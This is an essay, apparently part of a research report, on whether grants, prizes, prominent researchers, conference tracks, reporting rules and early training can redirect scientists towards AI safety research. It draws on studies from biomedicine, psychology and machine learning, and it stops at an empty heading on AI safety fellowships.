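Funders of AI safety have mostly used targeted calls like the NIH's. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The same month, the charity Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects on the science of AI safety. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and was supporting 60 projects.

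These programmes can't explain most of the recent growth in safety papers. Safety's share of papers at the main conferences had already risen from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024, before any of the three began. The last main conference of 2025 stopped taking submissions in May, too early for much of the new money to have produced results. Earlier grants may have helped, but only about 5 per cent of safety papers since 2019 credit Open Philanthropy in their acknowledgements, and it is by far the most frequently credited philanthropic funder.

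Paper acknowledgements show only some of a funder's influence. A grant can pay for a researcher's first safety project and lead to a second that doesn't acknowledge it. Researchers also learn from calls for proposals which problems funders think are worth solving, and an unsuccessful applicant may pursue the idea anyway. But some of the people who thank a safety funder were already working on safety, and the grant did not change their topic.

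Funders could test whether grants redirect researchers by comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. If a programme ranks its proposals, those just above and just below the cut-off should be of similar quality. The funder could measure how close each applicant's papers were to safety research before the decision and again two years later. If the winners had moved much further towards safety, the money probably made the difference. If both groups had moved equally far, the call for proposals might have encouraged them, or they might have been moving that way already.

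### Would money go further in machine learning?

It should take less money to redirect machine learning researchers than medical researchers. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a scientist who changes topic may have to buy several. Many machine learning researchers could take up a safety problem with the models and tools they already use. Because researchers are much more likely to respond to a call that is close to their existing work, a call for safety research on language models should also have far more potential applicants now than it would have had in 2019.

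Researchers whose work is already close to safety can also relabel it more easily. A group that is making image classifiers more reliable could describe its next paper as safety research and change little else. A funder can guard against this by asking applicants what they would do without the grant, but applicants have an incentive to exaggerate how much it would change their work. Comparing the proposal with their earlier papers, as Myers did, would be harder to manipulate, but a funder who rejected everyone with similar earlier work would also turn away the people best able to do the research.

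High company pay works against targeted funding. The wages and shares that OpenAI's London office gave its staff in 2025 were worth more than nine times the Alignment Project's fund. A grant can support a doctoral student for several years at university rates, but it can't match a company's offer when the student graduates. It is even less likely to attract someone who already works at one of these companies.

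If qualified people are scarce, extra money may also raise their pay instead of buying more research. In the 2016 review, Myers cites a study in which the economist Austan Goolsbee found that every 10 per cent increase in American government spending on research went with a 4 to 5 per cent rise in the wages of scientists in the areas it targeted. If all the money went on wages, nearly half the increase would have paid for the same work at a higher price. Other economists found no such effect in more recent data on university scientists, and suspect that Goolsbee's result reflected a general rise in graduate pay. The risk is probably greatest for the most specialised safety research, where a new funder may have to compete for the same few people as everyone else. A grant that helps a language model researcher move into closely related safety work adds to the number of people available.

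## Do prizes and famous scientists draw others to a topic?

A grant changes what its recipients do, but a prize may also influence people who never win it, because the whole field can see from it which work its leaders admire. Most research on this concerns recognition prizes, such as the Nobel, which juries give for finished work. Inducement prizes instead promise a reward to anyone who solves a stated problem. In 1714, for example, the British government offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude at sea.

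### Topics after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 recognition prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each winner to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave them 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They matched each of these with five topics in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize, based on six measures that included the numbers of papers, citations, newcomers and highly cited scientists.

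They measured the gap that opened after the prize as

Δ = log(Y) − log(M)

where Y is, for example, the number of papers on the prizewinning topic in a given year, and M is the average for its five matches. If both have grown equally, Δ is zero. Ten years after the prize it was about 0.335 for papers, which makes Y about 1.4 times M. Where the matched topics produced 100 papers, the prizewinning one produced 140.

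| Ten years after the prize | Prizewinning topics compared with their matches |
|---|---|
| Papers | +40% |
| Citations | +33% |
| New entrants | +37% |
| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) | +47% |
| Scientists who stayed with the topic | +55% |

Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing their first paper and had no earlier topic to leave, so prizes may affect where researchers start as much as whether they switch. Results also varied a lot around the average. Only 60 per cent of prizewinning topics outgrew the topics they were matched with, and chance alone would probably have produced about 50 per cent.

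The citation gap was larger when a prize rewarded recent work, belonged to a single discipline or came with money. Recency mattered most, as an increase of one standard deviation went with a 14.6 per cent rise in the gap, compared with 5.3 per cent for prizes specific to a discipline and 1.9 per cent for prizes with money. Uzzi's explanation in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study* is that a prize for recent research makes scientists expect a boom, while a prize for work done ten years earlier may make them think the best opportunities have gone.

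Extra NIH grants do not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues could check NIH funding for 2,853 of the topics. Before the prize, these topics received no more NIH money than their matches, and their funding stayed level afterwards, but they still grew faster. This comparison does not cover new university posts or money from companies and charities.

In an opinion piece, *Evaluating the Role of Scientific Awards*, Jin and Uzzi say the growth is much bigger than a typical increase in government funding would produce. They cite Myers's study of targeted grants, but that study did not measure how quickly topics grow, so the comparison is loose.

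### Did the prizes cause the growth?

Uzzi told Physics World that money does not seem to drive science and that "it is a prize that has that effect." In the study, Jin and colleagues are more careful and describe the relationship as non-causal.

Because of the matching, the prizewinning topics' faster growth can't be explained by a head start in earlier years or by the expansion of their whole discipline. But a jury can know things that publication counts don't yet show. Suppose everyone in a discipline is soon talking about a new technique, its inventor wins a prize the following spring, and hundreds of groups then take it up. They might have done so without the prize. Comparing the topic with its matches before and after the prize would not reveal this, because nothing unusual had happened in the ten years used for matching.

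Two of the results fit this account as well as they fit Uzzi's. Juries that reward recent work are the most likely to be reacting to a fresh breakthrough. The extra growth also began in the year after the prize, and work on many of the papers published that year must have started before the announcement.

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (2012), by the economists Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, examines the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939. At times the society used a strict rotation to choose which kinds of invention could compete, so it could not pick whatever was already popular. The prizes attracted many more competitors and seem to have improved the quality of patents, and medals had more effect than money. This is better evidence that a prize can itself draw people to a topic. But the inventors could also make money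 by selling their winning machines, an opportunity few scientists have with their research.

There is also evidence that prizes can drive people away from a topic. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied life scientists appointed as investigators by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which brings both honour and funding. After the announcement, other people's papers on closely related subjects lost citations compared with similar papers elsewhere. Some of that attention went to the winners, but other scientists also left those subjects to look for opportunities in others.

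This conflicts with the growth that Jin and colleagues found, though perhaps less than it seems, because a topic can gain new papers while the older papers closest to the winner's lose readers. Reschke and colleagues also found that the losses shrank or reversed depending on how novel and prestigious an area was. They theorize that a prize helps related work most in a very new field, where it can make the whole subject look legitimate. Much of AI safety would count as a very new field.

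A prize may also influence researchers more when work is hard to judge. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, found that appointment as a Hughes investigator gave a scientist's earlier papers only a small and brief rise in citations, though the rise was larger when the papers' quality was uncertain. Other researchers could therefore learn more from a respected jury's opinion of a safety method that is hard to test than from its opinion of a record benchmark score.

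### What happens when a star dies

Famous scientists can influence a topic simply by working on it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active in research, with similar subfields whose eminent scientists had survived. The timing of a death, especially a sudden one, has little to do with a subfield's prospects, so cause and effect are much clearer here than with prizes.

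After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, and everyone else published almost 9 per cent more. Within five years the increase had offset the decrease. Most of the increase came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. The number of their papers in the most cited 1 per cent rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the least cited quarter hardly changed.

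The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away deliberately. Only three of the 452 sat on NIH grant review panels in their last five years, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a dominant figure. In support, they found that papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13 per cent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but by less than 4 per cent, which could be chance, after the deaths of the others. They also found some signs that surviving collaborators could still discourage newcomers when they influenced grants and journals.

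Fame can attract some people to a topic and deter others. A student may join because a prizewinner has made the subject look promising, and then extend the prizewinner's ideas, while someone with a rival approach may stay away. Azoulay and colleagues found that most of the extra papers published after a star scientist's death did not build on the star's work, which suggests that they came from people who had stayed away. The team warns against applying its results to sciences that are organised differently, and machine learning changes so quickly that few people dominate a subfield for decades.

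Prizewinners may also leave the topic that made them famous. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians no older than 40, with contenders who had similar records. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, but afterwards the medallists published less and spent more of their time on unfamiliar subjects. The medal presumably gave them enough security to experiment, although prizewinners' work becomes more novel than that of comparable scientists several years before the prize, according to *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024).

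### Prizes for safety research

Machine learning has few prizes of the kind that Jin and colleagues studied. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) ranked the 99 most prestigious international science prizes and compared the number of winners in each field with the number of academics at leading American universities. None of the prizes was specifically for AI. Computer science received about 1.4 awards a year for every thousand academics, roughly a quarter of the rate in physics.

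This shortage affects capability research as much as safety research, so it can't explain why people prefer one to the other. It does mean that a new prize could stand out. Half of the 99 prizes date from after 1980, and a prize doesn't have to pay much to be prestigious. Agarwal and colleagues rank the Fields Medal fifth in prestige, although it pays only 15,000 Canadian dollars. Prize money would be a weak attraction in this field anyway, because the median prize pays each winner $167,000, a small fraction of what OpenAI's London staff received on average in 2025.

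A funder who created a safety prize to redirect researchers might undermine the prize. Uzzi warned in Times Higher Education's *Research areas that win science prizes ‘see 40 per cent growth’* (2021) that prizes help science only while people see them as credible and fair. He expected the benefit to shrink if juries began to award them "with the intention of driving growth on a topic".

The warning seems strongest for general prizes. If the jury of a prize for the best work in machine learning favoured safety papers to encourage more of them, other researchers would soon discount its choices. A prize that is openly for safety research isn't presented as a judgment of all machine learning, and its jury can still choose the best safety work. The Norwegian government created the Abel Prize for mathematics alone in the early 2000s, and Agarwal and colleagues already rank it seventh.

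Safety research has won several best-paper awards at machine learning conferences. In 2018 ICML gave one to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which showed that most of a group of recently accepted defences against adversarial attacks did not work. In 2024 it gave one to Khan and colleagues for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, an experiment in which two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. In 2025 ICLR honoured a paper on how shallow models' safety training is.

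These awards reward very recent work and belong to one discipline, the two features that went with the most topic growth in other sciences. But the prizes in the topic-growth study end in 2007, so its estimates do not cover these awards. Adversarial robustness led safety research for some years after its award, but it was already popular by 2018, which is why there were so many defences to break. Researchers could measure an award's effect by comparing what happens to the topics of winning papers with what happens to the topics of papers that reviewers scored just as highly but that won nothing.

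Inducement prizes are harder to design for safety, because the organiser has to say in advance what counts as success. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, invited proposals for getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Nobody could specify a full solution, so the center also paid for partial progress. It received 197 proposals and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

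The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began the same year, had a more measurable goal. It offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes but no first or second prizes. SafeBench, a later competition run by the Center for AI Safety, offered $250,000 for new safety benchmarks.

The number of entries shows that these competitions attracted attention, but it doesn't show that they changed what people work on. Someone can write a proposal in a few weekends and then go back to image recognition, and many entrants were probably already interested in safety. A better measure would compare what first-time entrants published two or three years later with the work of similar researchers who had not entered.

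### Famous converts

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics the following year. Bengio turned his research towards safety and in 2025 launched LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI systems. Like the Fields medallists, both were secure enough to try something new. LeCun was equally secure but remained sceptical of the catastrophic risks that worried the other two.

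Safety's share of conference papers rose sharply in 2024, which fits the idea that Hinton and Bengio influenced others. But both men were responding to the sudden progress of chatbots, which thousands of less famous researchers had also noticed. That progress could explain both their change of mind and everyone else's.

Bengio's influence might be easier to detect among the people who work near him. Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, is a leading source of safety papers. But it is also one of the largest academic centres for deep learning, so it would have produced many of them without his example. A test like the one Azoulay and colleagues ran could compare people who had written papers with Bengio before 2023 with similar researchers who had not. If his co-authors moved towards safety sooner or in greater numbers, his example probably influenced them, though it could still have had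 little effect on researchers who didn't know him.

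## Can conferences and journals change what gets studied?

A prize or a famous researcher's move into safety may interest other researchers in the subject, but their papers still have to get past reviewers. Conference organizers and journal editors can create a place for a kind of work, require authors to report certain information, or change how reviewers judge papers. They have tried all three, though rarely to change what people study.

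### The low status of data work

The closest test inside machine learning concerns data. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI systems for purposes such as detecting cancer or landslides. The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India.

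Interviewees said that work on models brought prestige, because it led to publications and citations, and so to jobs. Improvements to data were hard to track or reward. University courses had mostly used small, clean datasets, so many people had never learned to collect data themselves. Because data work was neglected, about 92 per cent of interviewees had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes trouble much later. For example, developers trained eye disease detection systems on spotless images, and the systems failed when there were specks of dust.

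Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked in universities, so the interviews are better evidence about developers than about the professors and students who write most conference papers. But the organisers of a new NeurIPS track described much the same incentives among their authors.

### A track for datasets and benchmarks

Before 2021, NeurIPS accepted fewer than five papers a year that mainly proposed a new dataset, and about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets, according to Vanschoren and Yeung in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*. They attribute this partly to reviewing rules designed for algorithms. For instance, reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, but authors often can't hide their names on a public dataset. The rules also didn't require reviewers to check how authors had collected the data or whether it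 would stay available.

The new track had its own criteria, let authors reveal their names and required them to document their data. Authors presented their papers alongside those from the main track.

| Year | Submissions | Accepted papers | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36% |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 33% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 497 | 25% |

NeurIPS organisers gradually brought the Datasets and Benchmarks track closer to the rest of the conference. Its papers appeared in separate proceedings in 2021 and have appeared in the main proceedings since 2022, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) puts the track's 2024 acceptance rate at 25.3 per cent, compared with 25.8 per cent in the main track. In 2025 the organisers of the two tracks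 also worked together to recruit reviewers and settle disagreements.

Data work still seems to have lower status than work on algorithms. *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, by the track's 2025 organisers Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, says that algorithmic innovation "often takes center stage". When NeurIPS surveyed 851 of the track's authors that year, a quarter thought the quality of reviews needed to improve, and some of them complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world impact. So even in a track made for datasets, reviewers did not entirely drop their usual standards.

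Some of the track's papers have become famous, including MATH, a set of competition problems that developers use to showcase their models' reasoning, and MT-Bench, a chatbot test. But a few famous papers are little evidence of how the typical one fares. *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) studied a software engineering conference that has had a data track since 2013 and found, less encouragingly, that the conference's data papers typically received fewer citations than its other papers.

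### Did the track create work or relocate it?

At first the track must mostly have attracted work that would have been done anyway. The first deadline was 4 June 2021, only months after the announcement, and a good dataset can take a year to build. Work on many of the first datasets submitted had probably started before the track existed. Without the track, researchers might have submitted these datasets to a conference on computer vision or language, or presented them as a minor part of a paper about a method.

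The later growth is harder to explain this way. Submissions to the track quadrupled between 2021 and 2025, while those to the main track rose about 2.4-fold. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to analyse more than 100,000 papers from 22 conferences, and found that the share presenting datasets or benchmarks rose from 10 per cent in 2022 to 18 per cent in 2025. If NeurIPS had only drawn papers away from the other conferences, the overall share would have stayed the same.

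But NeurIPS may deserve little of the credit. The 2025 data are incomplete. They include 7,269 papers from a group of five conferences, but three of the five, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted over 12,000 that year. The missing papers are probably from NeurIPS, which meets last. If so, the rise to 18 per cent happened at other conferences. Xue and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to large language models, which need new tests, and to growing interest in evaluating fairness, ethics and robustness.

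A comparison with similar conferences is more favourable to the track. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) notes that ICML and ICLR accept relatively few dataset and benchmark papers. The NeurIPS track may encourage such work, or authors may be saving their datasets for NeurIPS.

The track is defined by type of contribution rather than subject, and the subjects of its papers have followed those of the wider field. *Croissant Baker* (2026) classifies 165 of the 497 papers the track accepted in 2025 as mainly about language or language models, by far the largest group. A track for a neglected kind of work can therefore produce many capability benchmarks. A safety track would have to restrict the subject, which again raises the problem of deciding what counts as safety.

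### Impact statements

In 2020, NeurIPS tried requiring all authors to include a statement of their work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10 per cent of authors effectively opted out, which NeurIPS allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The rate was 25 per cent for theory papers and 1 per cent for papers on the social aspects of machine learning. Authors used synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure.

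*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) cites a survey of 50 researchers, who saw broader impact statements as a "burden". Most authors in the survey had spent less than two hours on theirs.

The requirement changed what people wrote. Birhane and colleagues examined 100 earlier papers and found that only two mentioned possible negative consequences, whereas 80 per cent of the 2020 statements used at least one synonym of "negative". The gap is large, even though the two measures are different.

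The NeurIPS requirement to write an impact statement is much less likely to have changed what people studied. Authors usually wrote the statement after finishing the research, and NeurIPS set no standard for it. A researcher could describe the surveillance risks of face recognition in two sentences and then start another face recognition project.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society. Any discussion now counted towards the page limit, so it competed for space with other material, although NeurIPS allowed an extra page. *FormCoach* (2025), a paper on exercise coaching, reproduces a later version of the checklist. Under that version's instructions, NeurIPS rejects without review any paper that omits the checklist, but answering "no" is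 generally not grounds for rejection.

Researchers might take questions about a project's effects on society more seriously if they had to answer them earlier. A multidisciplinary group at Stanford developed a review that requires researchers to consider these effects before they can receive funding, according to *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024). At that stage, they can still change the project or choose another.

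Reporting rules can work when they aim only to change what papers report. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compared 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track with papers in data journals. About 65 per cent of the NeurIPS papers discussed limits on where their data would apply, compared with 8 per cent of the journal papers, and 58 per cent discussed social concerns, compared with 12 per cent. The journals serve other sciences, so the track's rules can't account for the whole difference. It also matters whether the reporting is required. In 2025 NeurIPS required a machine-readable description of each dataset, and 86 per cent of accepted papers have one that works, but few authors filled in an optional extension on biases and sensitive content.

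### Registered reports and badges

Psychology journals have gone further with registered reports, in which reviewers assess the question and the planned method before the authors collect any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. In ordinary review, reviewers read a finished study and tend to prefer one whose hypothesis turned out to be right.

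In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the registered reports. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, which could have lowered the figure, but among those that tested something new it was still only 50 per cent. Researchers may also have chosen registered reports for hypotheses they doubted.

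Journals have also tried rewarding openness with a badge. In 2014, *Psychological Science* began printing one on papers whose authors had made their data public. Kidwell and colleagues reported in 2016 that the share of its papers with open data had risen from under 3 per cent to 39 per cent in about a year and a half, while the share at similar journals hardly changed. A later randomised trial at the medical journal *BMJ Open* found no noticeable effect. Perhaps the badge worked at *Psychological Science* because its editors were also promoting openness in other ways.

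Both reforms changed how psychologists did and reported their research, but neither required them to change topics. A memory researcher can register an experiment and earn a badge for sharing the data while continuing to study memory.

Registered reports could affect problem choice indirectly, because a student who tested a new safeguard could publish the result even if the safeguard failed. The promise to publish would also protect researchers who take on risky capability projects, so a venue that wanted to favour safety would have to reserve the format for safety research.

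Registered reports also don't fit machine learning well. Many experiments take only days, so authors could run one secretly and then "register" the plan that had worked. Two rounds of review are slow for researchers used to a new deadline every few months. Workshops at NeurIPS tried a version of the format in 2020 and 2021.

### Safety tracks and conferences

Safety researchers have several venues of their own. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the field's largest general conferences, added a track on safe and robust AI in 2023 and one on alignment in 2025. SaTML, an annual conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, began in 2023. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

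In 2026 NeurIPS renamed its datasets track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened its scope to include auditing and red-teaming. NeurIPS tells authors that they need not beat an earlier method and that negative results are welcome. This suits much safety research. But NeurIPS expects the wider scope to attract work that used to go to the main track, which would again move research between tracks without adding to it.

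Safety research clearly doesn't need a separate venue to grow. The recent growth in safety papers was at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have no safety track, so their ordinary reviewers must have accepted most of those papers. A dedicated venue would probably do more for subjects such as agent foundations, which ordinary reviewers may not know how to judge.

Whether a new safety conference attracts researchers depends on its prestige as well as its reviewers. Suppose a paper at a main conference is worth 10 units of credit. A student expects a 25 per cent chance of getting a capability paper accepted there, worth 2.5 units on average, and a 20 per cent chance for a safety paper, worth 2. At the new conference, the safety paper would have a 60 per cent chance, but a paper there is worth only 4 units, so submitting it would bring 2.4 units on average, still slightly less than the capability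 paper. If hiring committees came to value a paper there at 5 units, the average would rise to 3, and the student would have a reason to choose safety.

Sympathetic reviewers are of limited use if nobody outside the field respects their decisions. They may also be too lenient, especially in a small community whose members review each other's work. Capability researchers who never attend a safety conference won't come across its papers or be available to review them. The datasets track avoided many of these problems by staying inside NeurIPS, with the main track's proceedings and about the same acceptance rate. A hiring committee can recognize "NeurIPS" on a CV without knowing which track accepted the paper. A stand-alone conference has to build a reputation from scratch, but it can set standards that a general conference would resist.

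### When AI writes and reviews the papers

All of these reforms rely on reviewers who read papers carefully, but Su and Su note in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that submissions have grown much faster than the pool of good reviewers. AI systems can now write whole papers and review them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, modelled what might happen next. Authors choose between exploratory research and research designed to win acceptance. Reviewers choose between checking a paper carefully and relying on cheap signs of quality, such as polished writing or an automated score. An accepted paper is worth 1 unit to its author. Exploratory research costs 0.2 units and acceptance-oriented research 0.1. In the main example, authors can expect these payoffs:

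| Type of research | If reviewers are careful | If reviewers use cheap signs |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| Acceptance-oriented | 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 | 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 |

An author's payoff includes the chance of acceptance. If y is the share of reviews that rely on easily checked signs, choosing acceptance-oriented research changes that payoff by −0.1 + 0.4y, which is positive when y is above a quarter. Reviewers also respond to authors, because careful reading becomes more of a burden when there are many papers that took little effort to write. If x is the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research, reviewing less carefully changes a reviewer's payoff by −0.2 + 0.4x, which is positive when x is above a half.

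A research community therefore tends to end up with nearly everyone doing exploratory research and reviewing carefully, or with nearly everyone writing for acceptance and reviewing superficially. Conferences accept 65 per cent of papers in both cases, so their statistics would look the same. But if a paper written for acceptance has 60 per cent of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the community produces 40 per cent less value in the second case.

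AI can push a community towards that extreme even if reviewers stay careful. If it lets acceptance-oriented authors write two papers in the time an exploratory author needs for one, their payoff under careful review doubles to 0.70, compared with 0.45 from exploration.

Liu and colleagues use invented numbers, and they do not discuss safety or forecast what will happen at any real conference. But work on safety problems without an agreed test probably resembles the exploratory research they describe, since a superficial reviewer would have little to judge it by. Safety papers that report a higher score on a known benchmark would do better. The interpretability workshop at ICML 2026 received many careless AI-generated submissions, which suggests that a small venue could quickly be overwhelmed, whatever research its organisers wanted to encourage.

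Some of the evidence Liu and colleagues cite supports the worry. In one test, AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of papers that other AI systems had fabricated. In a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, human assessors tended to select proposals that people had rated as more novel, but GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did not. Newer models may well do better.

Organisers can still restore the good habits. In the example, guaranteeing careful, independently funded review for more than 75 per cent of submissions is enough, and so is giving careful reviewers a bonus of more than 0.2 units. The bonus can be temporary. If 80 per cent of authors and reviewers have already adopted the bad habits, a bonus of 0.3 that lasts long enough will change so many people's behaviour that the good habits survive without it. Liu and colleagues also suggest combining AI checks with registered reports and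 setting aside some places for uncertain but technically credible projects. A venue could reserve some of those places for safety projects.

Automation could also give organisers more control over how reviewers judge papers. Human reviewers in the datasets track kept favouring new methods after years of being told to value something else. An AI reviewer can apply a new instruction to 20,000 papers at once, although organisers would need to check that it did so sensibly. AI systems could also reduce the work of careful review by rerunning experiments and inspecting code.

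That would require authors to submit more than a paper. In another study that Liu and colleagues describe, auditors looked for hidden flaws in research done by AI systems. They were right 53.7 per cent of the time when they had only the manuscript, and 81.5 per cent when they also had the files from the research process. A conference could require these files with each submission, but companies would be reluctant to provide them for work on unreleased models and might publish even less of their safety research as a result.

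## Do fellowships and early training set what people work on?

A funder who wants an established professor to change topic has to offer something worth more than the skills, grants and reputation the professor has built up over twenty years. New graduates have much less to give up, and learning the methods of a safety subfield often takes them the same few months as learning those of any other. They also usually depend on a supervisor for their topic.

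Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, describe early research careers as both malleable and brittle. Young researchers can still change direction fairly easily, but a small setback can push them out of research. Needing a first job therefore makes them easy to influence and makes it risky to work on an unpopular topic.

### Physicians and the Vietnam draft

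The best evidence on early training comes from an NIH programme that began in 1953. It brought young physicians to the agency's campus, usually for two or three years, to learn research from its scientists. During the Vietnam War, the government was drafting about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year, and time at the NIH counted as military service. Many physicians with little interest in research therefore applied. Anthony Fauci, who later ran the NIH's institute for infectious diseases, recalled, "essentially, I came down to the NIH because I didn't have any choice".

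In 2015 an NIH archivist found boxes of index cards that historians had thought lost, with records of unsuccessful applicants for training at the NIH. Azoulay and colleagues used the cards to follow the careers of 3,075 men who had reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 trained at the NIH and 1,146 did not. All of them had wanted a place and passed a first selection, so the men who missed out are a much better comparison group than physicians in general.

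| | Trained at the NIH | Interviewed but did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 69% | 46% |
| First job in academic medicine | 76% | 57% |
| Publications over a career | 77.7 | 37.2 |
| Share of papers using molecular biology techniques | 25.9% | 15.9% |
| Share of papers using model organisms, such as mice or flies | 19.5% | 11.2% |

Some of these gaps existed before the training, because the NIH tended to choose applicants with stronger records. To correct for this, Azoulay and colleagues estimated e, the probability that an applicant with a given record would attend. In one version of the analysis, each attendee has a weight of 1/e and each non-attendee a weight of 1/(1 − e). Suppose ten applicants have records that give each an 80 per cent chance of attending. Eight attend and have a weight of 1.25 each, while two do not and have a weight of five each. Both groups then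 have a total weight of ten, so the difference in records no longer distorts the comparison.

Training at the NIH raised the chance of a first job in research by 15 to 21 percentage points, depending on how the effect was estimated. In the estimate with the most detailed weights, attendees also published over 60 per cent more papers after their training. Much of that increase came from more physicians becoming researchers, since physicians who treat patients full-time rarely publish.

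The programme also had a lasting effect on the kind of research they did. Attendees continued to do more laboratory work than similar non-attendees, and their clinical trials drew more often on research that connected laboratory findings with disease. Many non-attendees had trained in research elsewhere, and attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall. The effect therefore seems to come more from what the NIH taught and whom the physicians met there than from the extra time.

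Interviewers may still have noticed promise that the records do not show. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that this explains much, partly because unstructured interviews predict performance poorly. For example, Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought his literature degree had helped him get in because his interviewer's wife complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. The effect was also at least as large among applicants who had published nothing, about whom the interviewers had less information.

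There are several reasons to expect less from an AI safety fellowship. The draft brought in people who would otherwise have become ordinary doctors, but safety fellows volunteer, and many would probably have entered the field anyway. Safety fellowships are also much shorter. Physicians who stayed at the NIH for three years published about twice as much as non-attendees, and those who stayed for two published about one and a half times as much. Those who left within a year did no better than non-attendees, but there were only 12 of them. Later attempts to copy the programme elsewhere were not very successful, perhaps because no other institution had a draft to supply talented people.

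### Starting on a neglected topic

Training can give someone an unusual specialty, but employers may not want it. Stoeger and colleagues found that how easy a gene is to study strongly predicts how much attention it gets. They also found that junior scientists whose papers mainly concerned the least studied fifth of genes were less likely to become principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups. The New York Times (2018) described the gap for graduate students as large, and quoted Luís Amaral, a co-author of the study, as saying that "all the rewards are set up" for studying what others have already studied.

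The disadvantage seems to fall mainly on scientists who worked on very obscure genes. Those who worked on genes of middling popularity were almost as likely to lead a group as those who worked on the most popular fifth. The comparison also doesn't show that the topic itself held anyone back, because students who work on obscure genes may belong to poorer laboratories or have supervisors with fewer contacts.

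Working on a neglected topic may hurt young researchers partly because of timing. *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* notes that young faculty typically have contracts and grants of five years or less. A gene that nobody has studied offers no preliminary data for a grant application, and other scientists usually take more than two years to publish a follow-up that cites the first paper. By then the contract may be nearly over. Training grants do little to help, since Stoeger and colleagues found that research with NIH training grants concentrated on popular genes about as heavily as the rest of the literature.

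In 2019, when safety papers were still very rare, a student who chose safety was probably in the same position as someone studying an obscure gene. This is no longer true for students who choose interpretability or red-teaming, though it may still be true for those who choose agent foundations.

### AI safety fellowships

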